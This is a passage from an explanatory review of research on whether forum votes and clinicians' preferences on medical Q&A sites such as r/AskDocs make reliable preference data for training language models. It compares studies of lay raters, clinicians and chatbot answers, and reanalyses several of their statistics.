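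*The Myopia of Crowds* reports little sign of a bandwagon effect, which seems to conflict with the experiment on the news site. One possible explanation is that Stack Exchange puts higher-scoring answers first. Early votes move an answer up the page, where it attracts more votes, so some herding could appear in the data as an effect of position. The study was also observational, so it can't fully rule out that the top answers were longer and more popular because they were better. The paper suggests showing answers in random order or closing the voting after a while, either of which would make the votes more useful as training data.

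### What askers accept

Tone and credentials are harder to study because someone usually has to read the answers. Fu (2025), in *Enhancing vaccine communication in social Q&A*, did this for 511 vaccine questions on Medical Sciences Stack Exchange. They had 875 answers, of which the askers accepted 323, or 37%. Fu looked for features that predicted acceptance:

| Feature of the answer | Change in the odds of acceptance |
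|---|---|
| Includes personal experience | +48% |
| Acknowledges the asker's concern | +33% |
| Cites a data source (for each one) | +31% |
| Recommends an action | +26% |
| Says the writer is a health professional | +20% |
| Cites research (for each citation) | +20% |

Fu writes that a personal story made acceptance 47.8% more likely, but that figure is the increase in the odds, so the change in probability is smaller. An answer with an average 37% chance of acceptance would have about a 46% chance with a personal story, and about 41% with a statement that the writer is a health professional. An answer counted as acknowledging a concern even if the concern had no scientific basis, such as a fear of microchips in vaccines. Acknowledging such a fear can be a kind way to correct someone, and it needn't make the answer less accurate.

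Personal stories did well even though the site discourages too much personal experience. But Fu warns that the results don't show cause and effect, and the study didn't rate the answers' accuracy, so the accepted answers may also have been more accurate. The small effect of credentials may not hold on r/AskDocs, where moderators check credentials and a label displays them prominently. Fu also cites earlier research by Sharon and colleagues in which answers from self-identified health professionals were twice as likely to be chosen as best.

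### What professionals find when they check the answers

*Quality and clarity of health information on Q&A sites* (Chu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared lay choices with professional ones more directly. Registered nurses and library professionals judged 238 answers from Yahoo! Answers, a general question site that has since closed. They rated 46% of the answers as poor, and the health professionals' choice of best answer matched the users' choice only 60% of the time. That would be barely better than chance if each question had two answers, but well above chance if each had five. The researchers blame the mixing of medical information with social support and recommend separating the two.

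In another project on the same site, *Quality of health answers in social Q&A*, 40 librarians, 40 nurses and 40 users of the site rated 400 health answers instead of picking the best ones. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including accuracy, completeness and politeness. In a poster on the research, also titled *Quality of Health Answers in Social Q&A*, Oh reports that the librarians and nurses gave lower ratings than the users on most criteria. The groups did not differ significantly on politeness and empathy, which fits the idea that lay readers can judge an answer's manner better than its medical content.

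Higher ratings from users don't necessarily make the preference data bad, because preference training uses only the order of the answers. If users rated every answer one point higher than nurses did, both groups would still put the answers in the same order. Chu and colleagues' 60% is therefore more relevant, although it comes from a smaller set of answers.

Ameri and colleagues had two British physicians rate 900 questions and answers from nine sites, without telling them which site each came from. Answers were better on sites where experts wrote them, and this was the strongest predictor of quality. Whether a site had features such as voting or following other users didn't predict quality. This is weak evidence against using votes as labels, because the researchers compared whole sites, and a site's voters could reliably pick out the better answers even if its answers were poor overall.

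In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 300 posts with photos from Reddit's r/DermatologyQuestions and r/SkincareAddiction (a forum Askell and colleagues used for their preference pairs). Three dermatologists graded the highest-voted comment that offered a diagnosis. On scales of 1 to 5, these comments averaged 3.28 for accuracy and 2.33 for being misleading or potentially dangerous (5 is the most dangerous).

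In 31% of the posts, the top comment gave a diagnosis that none of the three dermatologists had made. Some of those diagnoses may have been right, since the dermatologists agreed with one another on only 52% of the posts and were working from patients' own photos. The dermatologists could also see the comment while making their own diagnosis, which may have pulled them toward it. The study didn't grade any lower-voted comments, so it can't show whether the top one was better than the rest. The study also cites a more favorable audit from 2016, which found that most of the information in 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox, on three websites including Reddit, was of reasonable quality.

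Doctors' answers also vary in quality. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A deep learning approach for predicting the quality*, had three medical professionals label 15,206 answers by physicians on Haodf, a Chinese consultation site without votes on answers. About 89% were labeled high quality and 11% low. The criteria for low quality included advertising, template replies and always telling patients to go straight to the hospital. A doctor who always did that would be unhelpful in general, but would be right to send the man with the red toe there.

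Cornelisse and colleagues collected the 50 most recent questions on r/AskDocs on one day in June 2025, each with its most upvoted physician-tagged reply. Four medical practitioners rated the replies, and in nine of the ten domains at least 45% of their ratings were negative. The rubric, which the researchers designed for AI output, was demanding for a hurried volunteer. It has a domain for citing sources, and the most serious flaw in a domain determines the rating. The replies may also have had few votes because the questions were so recent. Cornelisse and colleagues present the replies as examples of public answers, not as a measure of how well physicians perform.

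No published study appears to have tested whether higher-voted answers on r/AskDocs are more clinically accurate than lower-voted ones in the same thread. Clinicians could test this by rating pairs of answers without seeing the scores or usernames. About 200 pairs would usually be enough to distinguish 60% agreement with the voters from chance, and SHP's test set alone has enough pairs from the subreddit. The main expense would be having several clinicians read each pair, since they often disagree.

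### When votes can recover quality

Until someone does that study, there is a reasonable case for using votes. They come from many people and concern questions that patients asked. A paid panel of clinicians could rate only a tiny fraction of the same material. r/AskDocs moderators also exclude pseudoscience, so voters rarely have to choose between it and a doctor's answer.

Doctors can influence the result beyond their own votes, because lay readers who can't judge the medicine can still follow the label beside the username. Suppose 20 of the 80 lay voters in the model choose A because it has a physician label. B then needs more than 50 of the remaining 60 lay votes, or 83%, instead of 62.5%. If 30 lay voters follow the label, B can at best tie. A comment such as the nurse's "the doctor is right" might persuade some of the others. Following the label helps only if the labeled doctor is correct,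 and it can't help in threads where no clinician replies.

The statistical argument for large crowds also requires that each voter decide independently and be more likely than not to choose the better answer. Herding breaks the first condition. Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* describes an experiment with an online music market in which people could see which songs others had chosen. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. A forum's votes might similarly separate excellent answers from terrible ones while ranking the middle almost at random. But the researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see others' choices. Hiding the scores on a medical forum would give a better measure of what readers like, which helps only if readers tend to like accurate answers.

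Votes are more informative about accuracy when the two answers are equally pleasing. In the model, the 80 lay voters would then split evenly, and the 20 who can judge accuracy would decide the result. Answer A would win by 60 to 40, a reward gap of about 0.41, five times the gap that answer B had before. Developers could therefore look for pairs with similar length and tone, or statistically adjust for those features, before training on the votes. They would lose many pairs, and r/AskDocs supplies few to begin with.

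## Whether lay readers and clinicians prefer the safer answer

In rating studies, participants see answers without scores or usernames, so earlier votes and an answer's place in a thread don't affect their choices. These studies can therefore test whether lay readers can tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice, and whether clinicians avoid any mistakes lay readers make.

### What lay readers notice

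Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ran three online experiments with about 100 people each. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a site where registered physicians answer patients. They then had GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI reply was accurate, giving 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". The 56% of replies that scored at least 10 out of 12 counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% as low accuracy. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

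In the main rating experiment, 96 people read ten questions each, with one reply per question, without knowing who had written the reply. The replies came from a pool of 30 by doctors and 60 by the AI, half of them high-accuracy and half low-accuracy. Participants judged validity with a yes or no and rated the other qualities from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
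|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

High-accuracy AI replies scored significantly higher than the doctors' replies on validity, trust and completeness. The gaps between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI replies were smaller, and chance could explain them (the p-values were 0.12 to 0.18, above the usual 0.05 threshold). People were about as willing to follow low-accuracy advice as any other kind.

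The doctors may have lost points because readers found their replies harder to understand. Length doesn't explain the difference, since all three kinds of reply averaged 40 to 47 words. In one example, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor says no, explains that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and describes the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3's reply is that the surgery may help but "this is not guaranteed," which seems to confuse the condition with emphysema, the lung disease the surgery treats. The reply is easy to read and sounds suitably cautious, and only a reader who knows the two conditions are different would see the mistake.

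The data are weaker than either title suggests, partly because a "low accuracy" rating often didn't mean the reply was wrong. Physicians were supposed to answer "maybe" when the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. A reply with three "maybe" votes and one "yes" got 9 points, so it counted as low accuracy though nobody had called it inaccurate. These physicians also knew an AI had written the replies. In a separate comparison, physicians who didn't know the source rated AI and doctors' replies about equally accurate, while those who did know rated the AI's as less accurate. Some of the low-accuracy replies may therefore have been good.

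Readers also rated the more accurate AI replies slightly higher on trust, validity, completeness and willingness to follow the advice. If the trust ratings were normally distributed with the published averages and spreads, a random high-accuracy reply would get a higher rating than a random low-accuracy one about 56% of the time. The study is too small to rule out no preference at all, but it doesn't show that lay readers are insensitive to accuracy, and a small preference could matter if many people vote.

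In another experiment, the researchers told participants that all the replies were written by a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. High-accuracy AI replies averaged a trust rating of 4.55 with the doctor label and 4.10 with the AI label. The labels made no significant difference to trust in low-accuracy replies. This is mildly encouraging for r/AskDocs, because it suggests that a doctor's label may not make readers trust bad advice much more. But one experiment that failed to find an effect is weak evidence.

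### When patients and doctors judge the same answers

For a more direct test, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, asked patients and doctors to rate the same answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Each question had one answer from a book written mainly by specialists and one from ChatGPT, and the raters didn't know which was which. Three specialists rated the book's answers as more accurate, while three patients favored ChatGPT's on accuracy. Both groups rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete.

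The patients had all lived with the disease for at least a year and had at least an undergraduate education, so they were probably better informed than most people voting on a forum. But each group had only three people, so one person's taste could account for much of the disagreement. Overall, raters preferred ChatGPT's answer almost half the time (48.4%).

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 30 posts from r/AskDocs. They then showed the answers to five physicians and ten lay people without naming the models. The physicians clearly distinguished between the models, rating ChatGPT best for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay raters liked all three about equally.

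But the two groups answered different questions. The lay raters scored whether an answer was trustworthy, easy to understand and possible to act on. Nobody asked them about accuracy or harm, and if someone had, they might have rated one model above another. More worrying for vote-based training, lay readers tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, however, lay readers put more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate.

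Patients' trust in a chatbot can also depend on what a message asks for. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. When the message called for a medical decision, patients gave the chatbot one of the two lowest trust ratings 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians. When it asked for general education, the figure was 22% for both. This may be because the chatbot's replies to the decision messages looked incomplete. Patients rated 35% of them as not complete or only slightly complete, compared with 12% of the physicians'. If so, lay readers may be worse at spotting bad advice when it looks thorough.

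### Whether clinicians choose the safer answer

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preferred, Not Safer* that replacing lay raters with clinicians isn't enough to ensure that the preferred answer is the safer one. They analyzed 26,804 choices made by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries on MOOVE, a platform for evaluating medical language models. The clinicians compared answers from 13 models without knowing which model wrote each answer. The prompts were patient cases and clinical questions, not forum posts.

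MOOVE also asks clinicians to rate answers from −2 to +2 on separate criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or −2 means the answer could mislead someone or is dangerous. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the researchers had the data they needed on both answers, including ratings by the clinician who made the choice. For each criterion $k$, they subtracted the rejected answer's rating from the chosen answer's:

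$$\Delta_k = s_k(\text{chosen}) - s_k(\text{rejected})$$

The safety contradiction rate is the share of choices where $\Delta_k$ is below zero, meaning the clinician chose the answer they had rated as worse. The safety non-informativeness rate is the share where $\Delta_k$ is zero or below, so it includes ties as well as contradictions. The last two columns below follow from these rates by subtraction.

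| Criterion | Chosen answer worse | Chosen answer no better | Tied | Chosen answer better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

In 19.8% of choices, the chosen answer had no advantage on any available safety criterion. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

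The same numbers support a more favorable reading. Clinicians gave the two answers different harmlessness ratings in 58% of comparisons, and in those cases they chose the safer answer 93% of the time (54 out of 58). For accuracy the figure is 97%. Converted with the Bradley–Terry model, 54 wins to 4 losses is a reward gap of

$$\ln\frac{54}{4} \approx 2.6$$

in favor of the safer answer. Clinicians rarely preferred an answer that they themselves considered more dangerous.

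Most of the "no better" choices were ties, and a tie isn't necessarily a failure. Choosing the clearer of two safe answers is reasonable, but if both are dangerous, the resulting preference pair still trains a model to write one dangerous answer instead of another. A five-step scale can also miss small differences. Tied pairs can teach a model about presentation but little about safety, and they made up 42% of the comparisons on harmlessness.

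The 93% figure may also be too high. The same person chose an answer and rated it, so a clinician who liked one answer overall may have rated it higher on everything. Another clinician's safety ratings might match the choice less often, given how much the clinicians in Cornelisse and colleagues' study disagreed.

### Popular models and safe models

*Preferred, Not Safer* also compares whole models, where its case at first looks stronger. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the model clinicians preferred most, received a failing harmlessness rating (−1 or −2) 18.0% of the time, the highest rate in the main results. Llama 3.3, which ranked second to last in preference, failed 6.8% of the time.

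However, the next two models in the ranking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, had low failure rates of 7.2% and 5.0%. Ranking the 12 models by the paper's published figures gives a correlation of only about 0.07 between being preferred and having few harmlessness failures. Without GPT-OSS, the correlation rises to about 0.38, so one unusual result can change the conclusion when there are so few models. The paper's chart gives −0.64, which the published figures don't reproduce.

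The models also faced different tasks. Clinicians tested some of them on images such as electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), and those models failed 35% to 53% of the electrocardiogram tasks. A model's failure rate depends on how hard its tasks were, whereas a preference score comes from comparing two answers to the same question. The two measures could therefore disagree even if clinicians always chose the safer answer. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed between models and warn against treating their results as a safety ranking.

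### How much presentation matters

If safety doesn't decide every choice, something else must. Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict each choice from different groups of features, using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell(\hat\beta)}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell(\hat\beta)$ is the fitted model's log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed choices are under the model, and $\ell_0$ is the log-likelihood from guessing 50–50. A value of 0 means no improvement on guessing, and 1 means perfect prediction. The right-hand column converts each value into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the clinician's choice.

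| Features used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0 | 50% |
| Refusing to answer, or sending the patient to care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Harmlessness and accuracy | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of the above | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper concludes that length, clarity and completeness, which it calls surface features, slightly outweigh safety. But 73% and 75% are very close, and the surface group has three features while the safety group has two. The groups also overlap heavily, because an answer that is accurate and harmless is often clear and complete too, so each group predicts most of what the other does. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18, and doing the reverse raises it by about 0.14.

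Classifying completeness as a surface feature is questionable, especially since clinicians rated it. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives examples of important information that a chatbot might leave out. A person with alcoholism who wants to quit drinking needs to know that withdrawal can be physically dangerous, and a parent asking about a fever needs to know that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 100.4°F needs emergency care. A clinician who prefers the answer with the warning is choosing the safer one, but the regression could treat that choice as evidence for surface appeal.

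Answer length is more purely a matter of presentation. Clinicians on MOOVE tended to choose longer answers, and the paper reports that these failed on harmlessness about twice as often as shorter ones (50% compared with 23%). Both rates are higher than the overall failure rate of any model in the main results, so they can't come from the same set of ratings, and relying on them would be unwise.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, also found that clinicians preferred longer answers. On their site, clinicians enter their own question, read answers from two randomly chosen models and pick one, or choose "tie" or "neither." The researchers collected 1,571 preferences across 12 models. The preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters, about 15% more than the others. Once the analysis accounted for formatting and which models wrote the answers, length no longer had a significant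 effect, but bold text still made an answer more likely to win. Adjusting for style barely changed the ranking of the models, but this adjustment can't show whether clinicians picked the more accurate answer in a given comparison.

MedArena also let clinicians explain their choices, which they did for 153 of the 1,571 preferences. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. For questions about communicating with patients, which are the closest to forum questions, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity.

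Clinicians may still care about accuracy at least as much as detail. If both answers are correct, accuracy can't be the reason for choosing one. Some of the categories also overlap. The "references" category included a complaint that an answer cited a nonexistent reference and a comment about a recent change in guidelines, though both are about accuracy. Fewer than one in ten preferences came with a reason, so the fifth of those reasons that mentioned accuracy amounts to about 30 comments. The researchers warn that clinicians may prefer persuasive answers that are wrong.

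When one answer is much better, raters can prefer the more accurate one almost every time. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience compared physicians' and a chatbot's replies to 70 questions about medication. They preferred the physician's reply in 97% to 100% of cases, and all three found factual errors more often in the chatbot's. Yet they agreed much more about which reply was better (0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about which replies contained errors (0.49). Consistent preference labels therefore don't prove that raters noticed the same mistakes.

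The evaluators may also have recognized the chatbot's style. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians who chose to guess whether an AI or a clinician had written a reply about diabetes were right 87.5% of the time. Lay participants in Shekar and colleagues' study were right about half the time. Since physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study rated replies lower when they knew an AI had written them, hiding the author's name may not fully remove a clinician's bias. This bias should matter less on MOOVE and MedArena, where both answers come from AI.

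### What this means for forum votes

These results can be put into the voting model from the previous section, where 20 of 100 voters can judge accuracy and all of them choose answer A, the accurate one. Suppose they choose it 93% of the time instead, as the MOOVE clinicians did with the safer answer. Answer B, the more pleasing one, now gets an average of 1.4 votes from the experts, so it needs 48.6 of the 80 lay votes:

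$$p > \frac{48.6}{80} \approx 0.61$$

The break-even point was 62.5% with perfect experts, so their occasional mistakes hardly change it. What the other 80 voters prefer matters far more.

If lay voters chose the more accurate answer 56% of the time, as the trust ratings loosely suggest, A would win by about 63 votes to 37. But that estimate comes from comparisons between AI replies, which probably had a similar style. A doctor's hurried forum reply may be more accurate but harder to read than the reply next to it. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, high-accuracy AI replies scored about 0.2 points higher on trust than low-accuracy ones. The low-accuracy AI replies also scored about 0.2 points higher than the doctors' replies, which readers found harder to understand. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they suggest that clear writing could cancel out any preference lay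 readers have for accuracy. In the toe thread, the doctor's advice is probably easy enough to understand, but the friendly user's four paragraphs look kinder and more complete.

Having clinicians choose between forum answers would therefore be an improvement, and asking them separately about safety would be better still. Elhassan and colleagues use such ratings to reverse the preference label when a clinician prefers one answer but rates the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This would change at most about 6% of the labels in the 5,168 comparisons with full ratings, because clinicians' preferences rarely conflicted with their ratings.

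Labels from lay users might need many more corrections. The ClinAlign project found that physicians' choices matched users' labels only 60–64% of the time. Some of the disagreements will be about tone or detail, and a developer who has only the votes can't tell which ones are about safety.

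## How clinicians' forum answers compare with model answers

A developer who distrusts votes could instead mark the verified clinician's reply as the chosen answer in every pair. That helps only if the clinician's reply is better than the alternative, which is now often a language model's answer. In most studies, raters prefer the model's answer. Doctors seem to have an advantage when the patient has asked the wrong question.

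### Doctors against ChatGPT on r/AskDocs

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly drew 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on r/AskDocs in October 2022. That December, they pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which had been released about three weeks earlier. Three members of a team of five health professionals then read each question with both replies, unlabeled and in random order. They chose the better reply and rated both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy.

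| | Physicians | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Average quality | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Quality below acceptable | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Quality good or very good | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Average empathy | 2.15 | 3.65 |

The raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, noted that ratings like these could easily become training data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 78.6% preference rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.3 in the chatbot's favor. If a developer instead labeled the physician's reply as the preferred one in every pair, these raters would disagree with the label almost four times in five. Supervised fine-tuning on the physicians' replies wouldn't require comparing them with the chatbot's,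 but more than a quarter of the examples would be below acceptable quality.

The raters didn't always prefer the reply that scored higher for quality. In one published example, someone had hit their head on a metal bar while running and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed warning signs, such as vomiting, confusion and neck stiffness, and said to rush to the emergency room if any developed within 24 hours. This reply averaged 4.67 for quality and ChatGPT's averaged 4.33, but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's, which scored twice as high for empathy. They may also have preferred it for medical reasons, since it recommended an examination whether or not those signs appeared and mentioned neck pain as a reason to see a doctor.

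### Objections to the comparison

Martyn Thomas, a professor of IT, pointed out to the Science Media Centre that neither the doctors nor ChatGPT had the patients' medical histories. The raters didn't have them either, and didn't know what happened to the patients afterward, so they could give a high score to a reply that was reassuring but wrong. When someone asked about a swallowed toothpick, ChatGPT said that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had passed through. The physician said only that it had probably reached the intestines. James Davenport, also a professor of IT, considered the physician's reply more accurate, but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's.

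Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked accuracy separately, though the raters considered it as part of quality. They also acknowledge that the raters were coauthors and may have mistaken length for empathy. Hiding the names may not have helped much because, as Davenport argued, the chatbot's replies were probably easy to recognize by their length and style.

Length is the easiest of these problems to examine. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% among the longer half of the physicians' replies, which implies about 86% among the shorter half. It was 62.0% among the longest quarter, but even those replies were mostly shorter than ChatGPT's, since the published quartiles imply that they averaged at most about 173 words. A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer, and the doctor's reply in the toe thread had 17.

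Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, addressed both length and accuracy. They took 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs, told three chatbots to keep to the physicians' average of 125 words, and had cancer specialists rate accuracy separately. One of the chatbots used GPT-3.5, so its lead over the physicians can be compared across the two studies:

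| GPT-3.5's lead over physicians (5-point scale) | Ayers and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average words, GPT-3.5 and physicians | 211 and 52 | 136 and 125 |
| Quality | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Empathy | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy | Not rated separately | 0.15 (not significant) |

Length probably explains a good part of the change, but it may not explain all of it, because the questions and raters also differed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. At 140 words, its answers scored 0.41 higher than the physicians' on accuracy, a statistically significant difference, so length alone can't explain why the specialists preferred them.

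Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023), in *Machine-Made Empathy?*, raised a different objection, that the doctors were writing in the style of a social network and ChatGPT might have seemed less empathetic if told to write like a Reddit user. This is a good reason not to conclude that doctors lack empathy. The objection matters less for training, because a model trained on r/AskDocs learns from replies in that same style.

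Doctors can do much better when they have time and a colleague to check their work. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators almost always preferred the physicians' replies, which came from a hospital's drug information center. A team drafted each reply, and a senior physician had to approve it. The chatbot was again GPT-3.5, and evaluators used the same quality scale as Ayers and colleagues. The least experienced evaluator gave the physicians' replies a median of 5 and the chatbot's a median of 2. Almost all of the center's questions came from other doctors, so the tasks weren't the same, but the contrast suggests that the forum replies were weak more because doctors were volunteering on a forum than because they lacked knowledge.

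### Newer models and patients' ratings

More recent studies have mostly confirmed the preference for models. *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 physicians between March and May 2025. Each ranked three unlabeled answers to r/AskDocs questions, one from a verified physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta AI. The physicians' answers were drawn from a pool of recent, highly rated ones but still ranked last, with an average rank of 2.53, compared with 1.63 for GPT-4 and 1.83 for Meta AI. GPT-4 beat the physician in 118 of 150 comparisons (79%), almost the same as ChatGPT's share in 2023.

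The survey provides little evidence about regional differences, despite its title. It had 25 respondents in North America and 13 in Africa, but only one in Europe. More than half of all respondents had practiced for under five years, and surgeons, who may not answer many questions like these, were the largest group. Respondents had to choose the response that "most appropriately answers the question," which could have counted against a doctor who thought the question was the wrong one to ask.

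Cornelisse and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the 50 recent r/AskDocs questions in their study. The four practitioners rated the physicians' replies significantly worse than the models' in every domain except citing sources. The researchers left the models' formatting and links in place, so the practitioners could probably tell which answers came from AI.

Patients also seem to prefer model answers to doctors' answers, even when the doctors are specialists writing for a study. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (Vedder, Blank and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery from German support groups and clinic visits. Two surgical experts and GPT-4o answered them, and 189 patients rated the answers without knowing their source.

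| Patients' rating | Experts | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Length (3 is ideal, 5 is far too long) | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Empathy | 3.2 | 4.1 |

The patients preferred GPT-4o's answer 64.9% of the time and the experts' 18.5%, with the rest tied. They found GPT-4o's answers slightly too long and the experts' too short. The experts averaged 262 characters and GPT-4o averaged 607. If the length ratings rose steadily between those averages, the ideal would be about 470 characters, a short paragraph. An r/AskDocs post usually gives more detail than these questions did and may need a longer answer, but a model trained to keep lengthening its answers would eventually displease patients too.

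Another expert, who also didn't know the source of each answer, judged that 13 of GPT-4o's answers and 9 of the experts' needed correcting. A difference of four in 200 could easily be due to chance. One of the 13 GPT-4o answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. This omission would not have shown up in the patients' ratings of completeness, which favored GPT-4o by more than a point.

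### What is in the doctors' replies

For *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025), trained students coded 65 of the reply pairs from Ayers and colleagues' study without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians' replies scored 2.42 for seeming hurried and ChatGPT's scored 1.11. The physicians' replies were also slightly more directive. ChatGPT's longer replies did more to acknowledge the patient's feelings and encourage follow-up, and they also contained more biomedical information. A reply asked for more information in only 12 of the original 195 exchanges, so the doctors' replies provide few examples of good follow-up questions.

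Still, some of the doctors' replies include a judgment that ChatGPT's lack. One patient in Ayers and colleagues' study had been coughing for three to four weeks and was losing sleep. ChatGPT suggested fluids, a humidifier, cough medicine and seeing a health care provider. The physician said the cough might be mild asthma if it was worse at night, and that an inhaler might be worth trying. ChatGPT's reply got slightly higher ratings for quality and empathy, but two of the three raters preferred the physician's.

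Doctors are also willing to say that something can wait. When a man who had found a hard lump on his penis asked whether he needed emergency care, a physician told him that it wasn't an emergency, that the emergency department could do little before Monday, and that he should take the first available appointment. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between 36 medical students and four language models, using cases partly drawn from r/AskDocs. The students answered that a patient could manage at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never gave that answer. The models were older, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, and medical students may be less cautious than practicing doctors. Still, a model trained on forum doctors' answers might learn when not to send people to a clinic.

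Doctors' replies may be most useful when they catch a mistake in the patient's reasoning. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reproduces an exchange with a 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspects a narrowed aorta. The patient has read that people with the condition live to 35 on average if it isn't treated in infancy. The doctor explains that the figure describes people who never get treatment. ChatGPT sympathizes, describes the condition and suggests a mental health professional, but never mentions the figure that frightened the patient. But the doctor also promises that the patient won't "drop dead suddenly," even though the same reply lists aortic dissection, which can kill without warning, as a possible complication.

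### When doctors answer a different question

Sambara and colleagues call this kind of response redirection if the doctor also leaves the original question unanswered. To find examples, they took the exchanges in MedRedQA, removed those that referred to images, had edits or were too short, and had GPT-5 analyze the remaining 33,090. With the toe thread, the analysis would go roughly as follows:

1. Summarize the patient's question: how can he best remove the splinter?
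2. Infer the question that the doctor answered: how soon does a person with diabetes and a red, injured toe need care?
3. Compare them. The exchange counts as redirection only if the questions differ, the doctor rejects or replaces the patient's premise, and the reply doesn't reasonably answer the original question.
4. List the assumptions that the doctor corrected, in this case that it is safe to treat the toe at home.

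If the doctor had written only "Urgent care or ER," a second filter would have removed the exchange, because a bare referral contains no medical claim. The definition also excludes replies in which a doctor corrects a mistake and then answers the question anyway, so the forum contains more corrections than the dataset.

GPT-5 flagged 1,415 exchanges. The researchers removed 217 in which the doctor seemed to be responding to something missing from the post, and another 95 for other reasons. That left 1,103, or 3.3% of the exchanges analyzed.

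A physician reviewed 300 flagged exchanges and found 7 that didn't belong, then reviewed 60 unflagged ones and found one that GPT-5 had missed. The paper describes both error rates as around or below 2%, but there were 22 times as many unflagged exchanges as flagged ones, so one miss in 60 would mean about 530 missed cases, half the number in the dataset. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 2,800 missed cases, and redirection could be much more common on the forum than 3.3%.

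Most of the cases are less urgent than the toe thread. GPT-5 sorted 100 of them into overlapping categories and classed only 3 as emergencies. It classed 81 as involving a mistaken premise, such as an assumed diagnosis, and 32 as needing an examination or tests before anyone could answer.

### How often models go along with the mistake

The researchers gave those 100 questions to five models and measured whether each answer corrected any of the false assumptions, and whether it accommodated them by providing what the patient had asked for. Physicians wrote a test for each question. For the splinter question, the test was whether the answer described how to remove the splinter. GPT-5 then applied the tests, and its judgments matched those of two physicians 93% of the time.

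An answer can both correct a mistake and accommodate it. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the highest possible share of answers that corrected a mistake without accommodating it.

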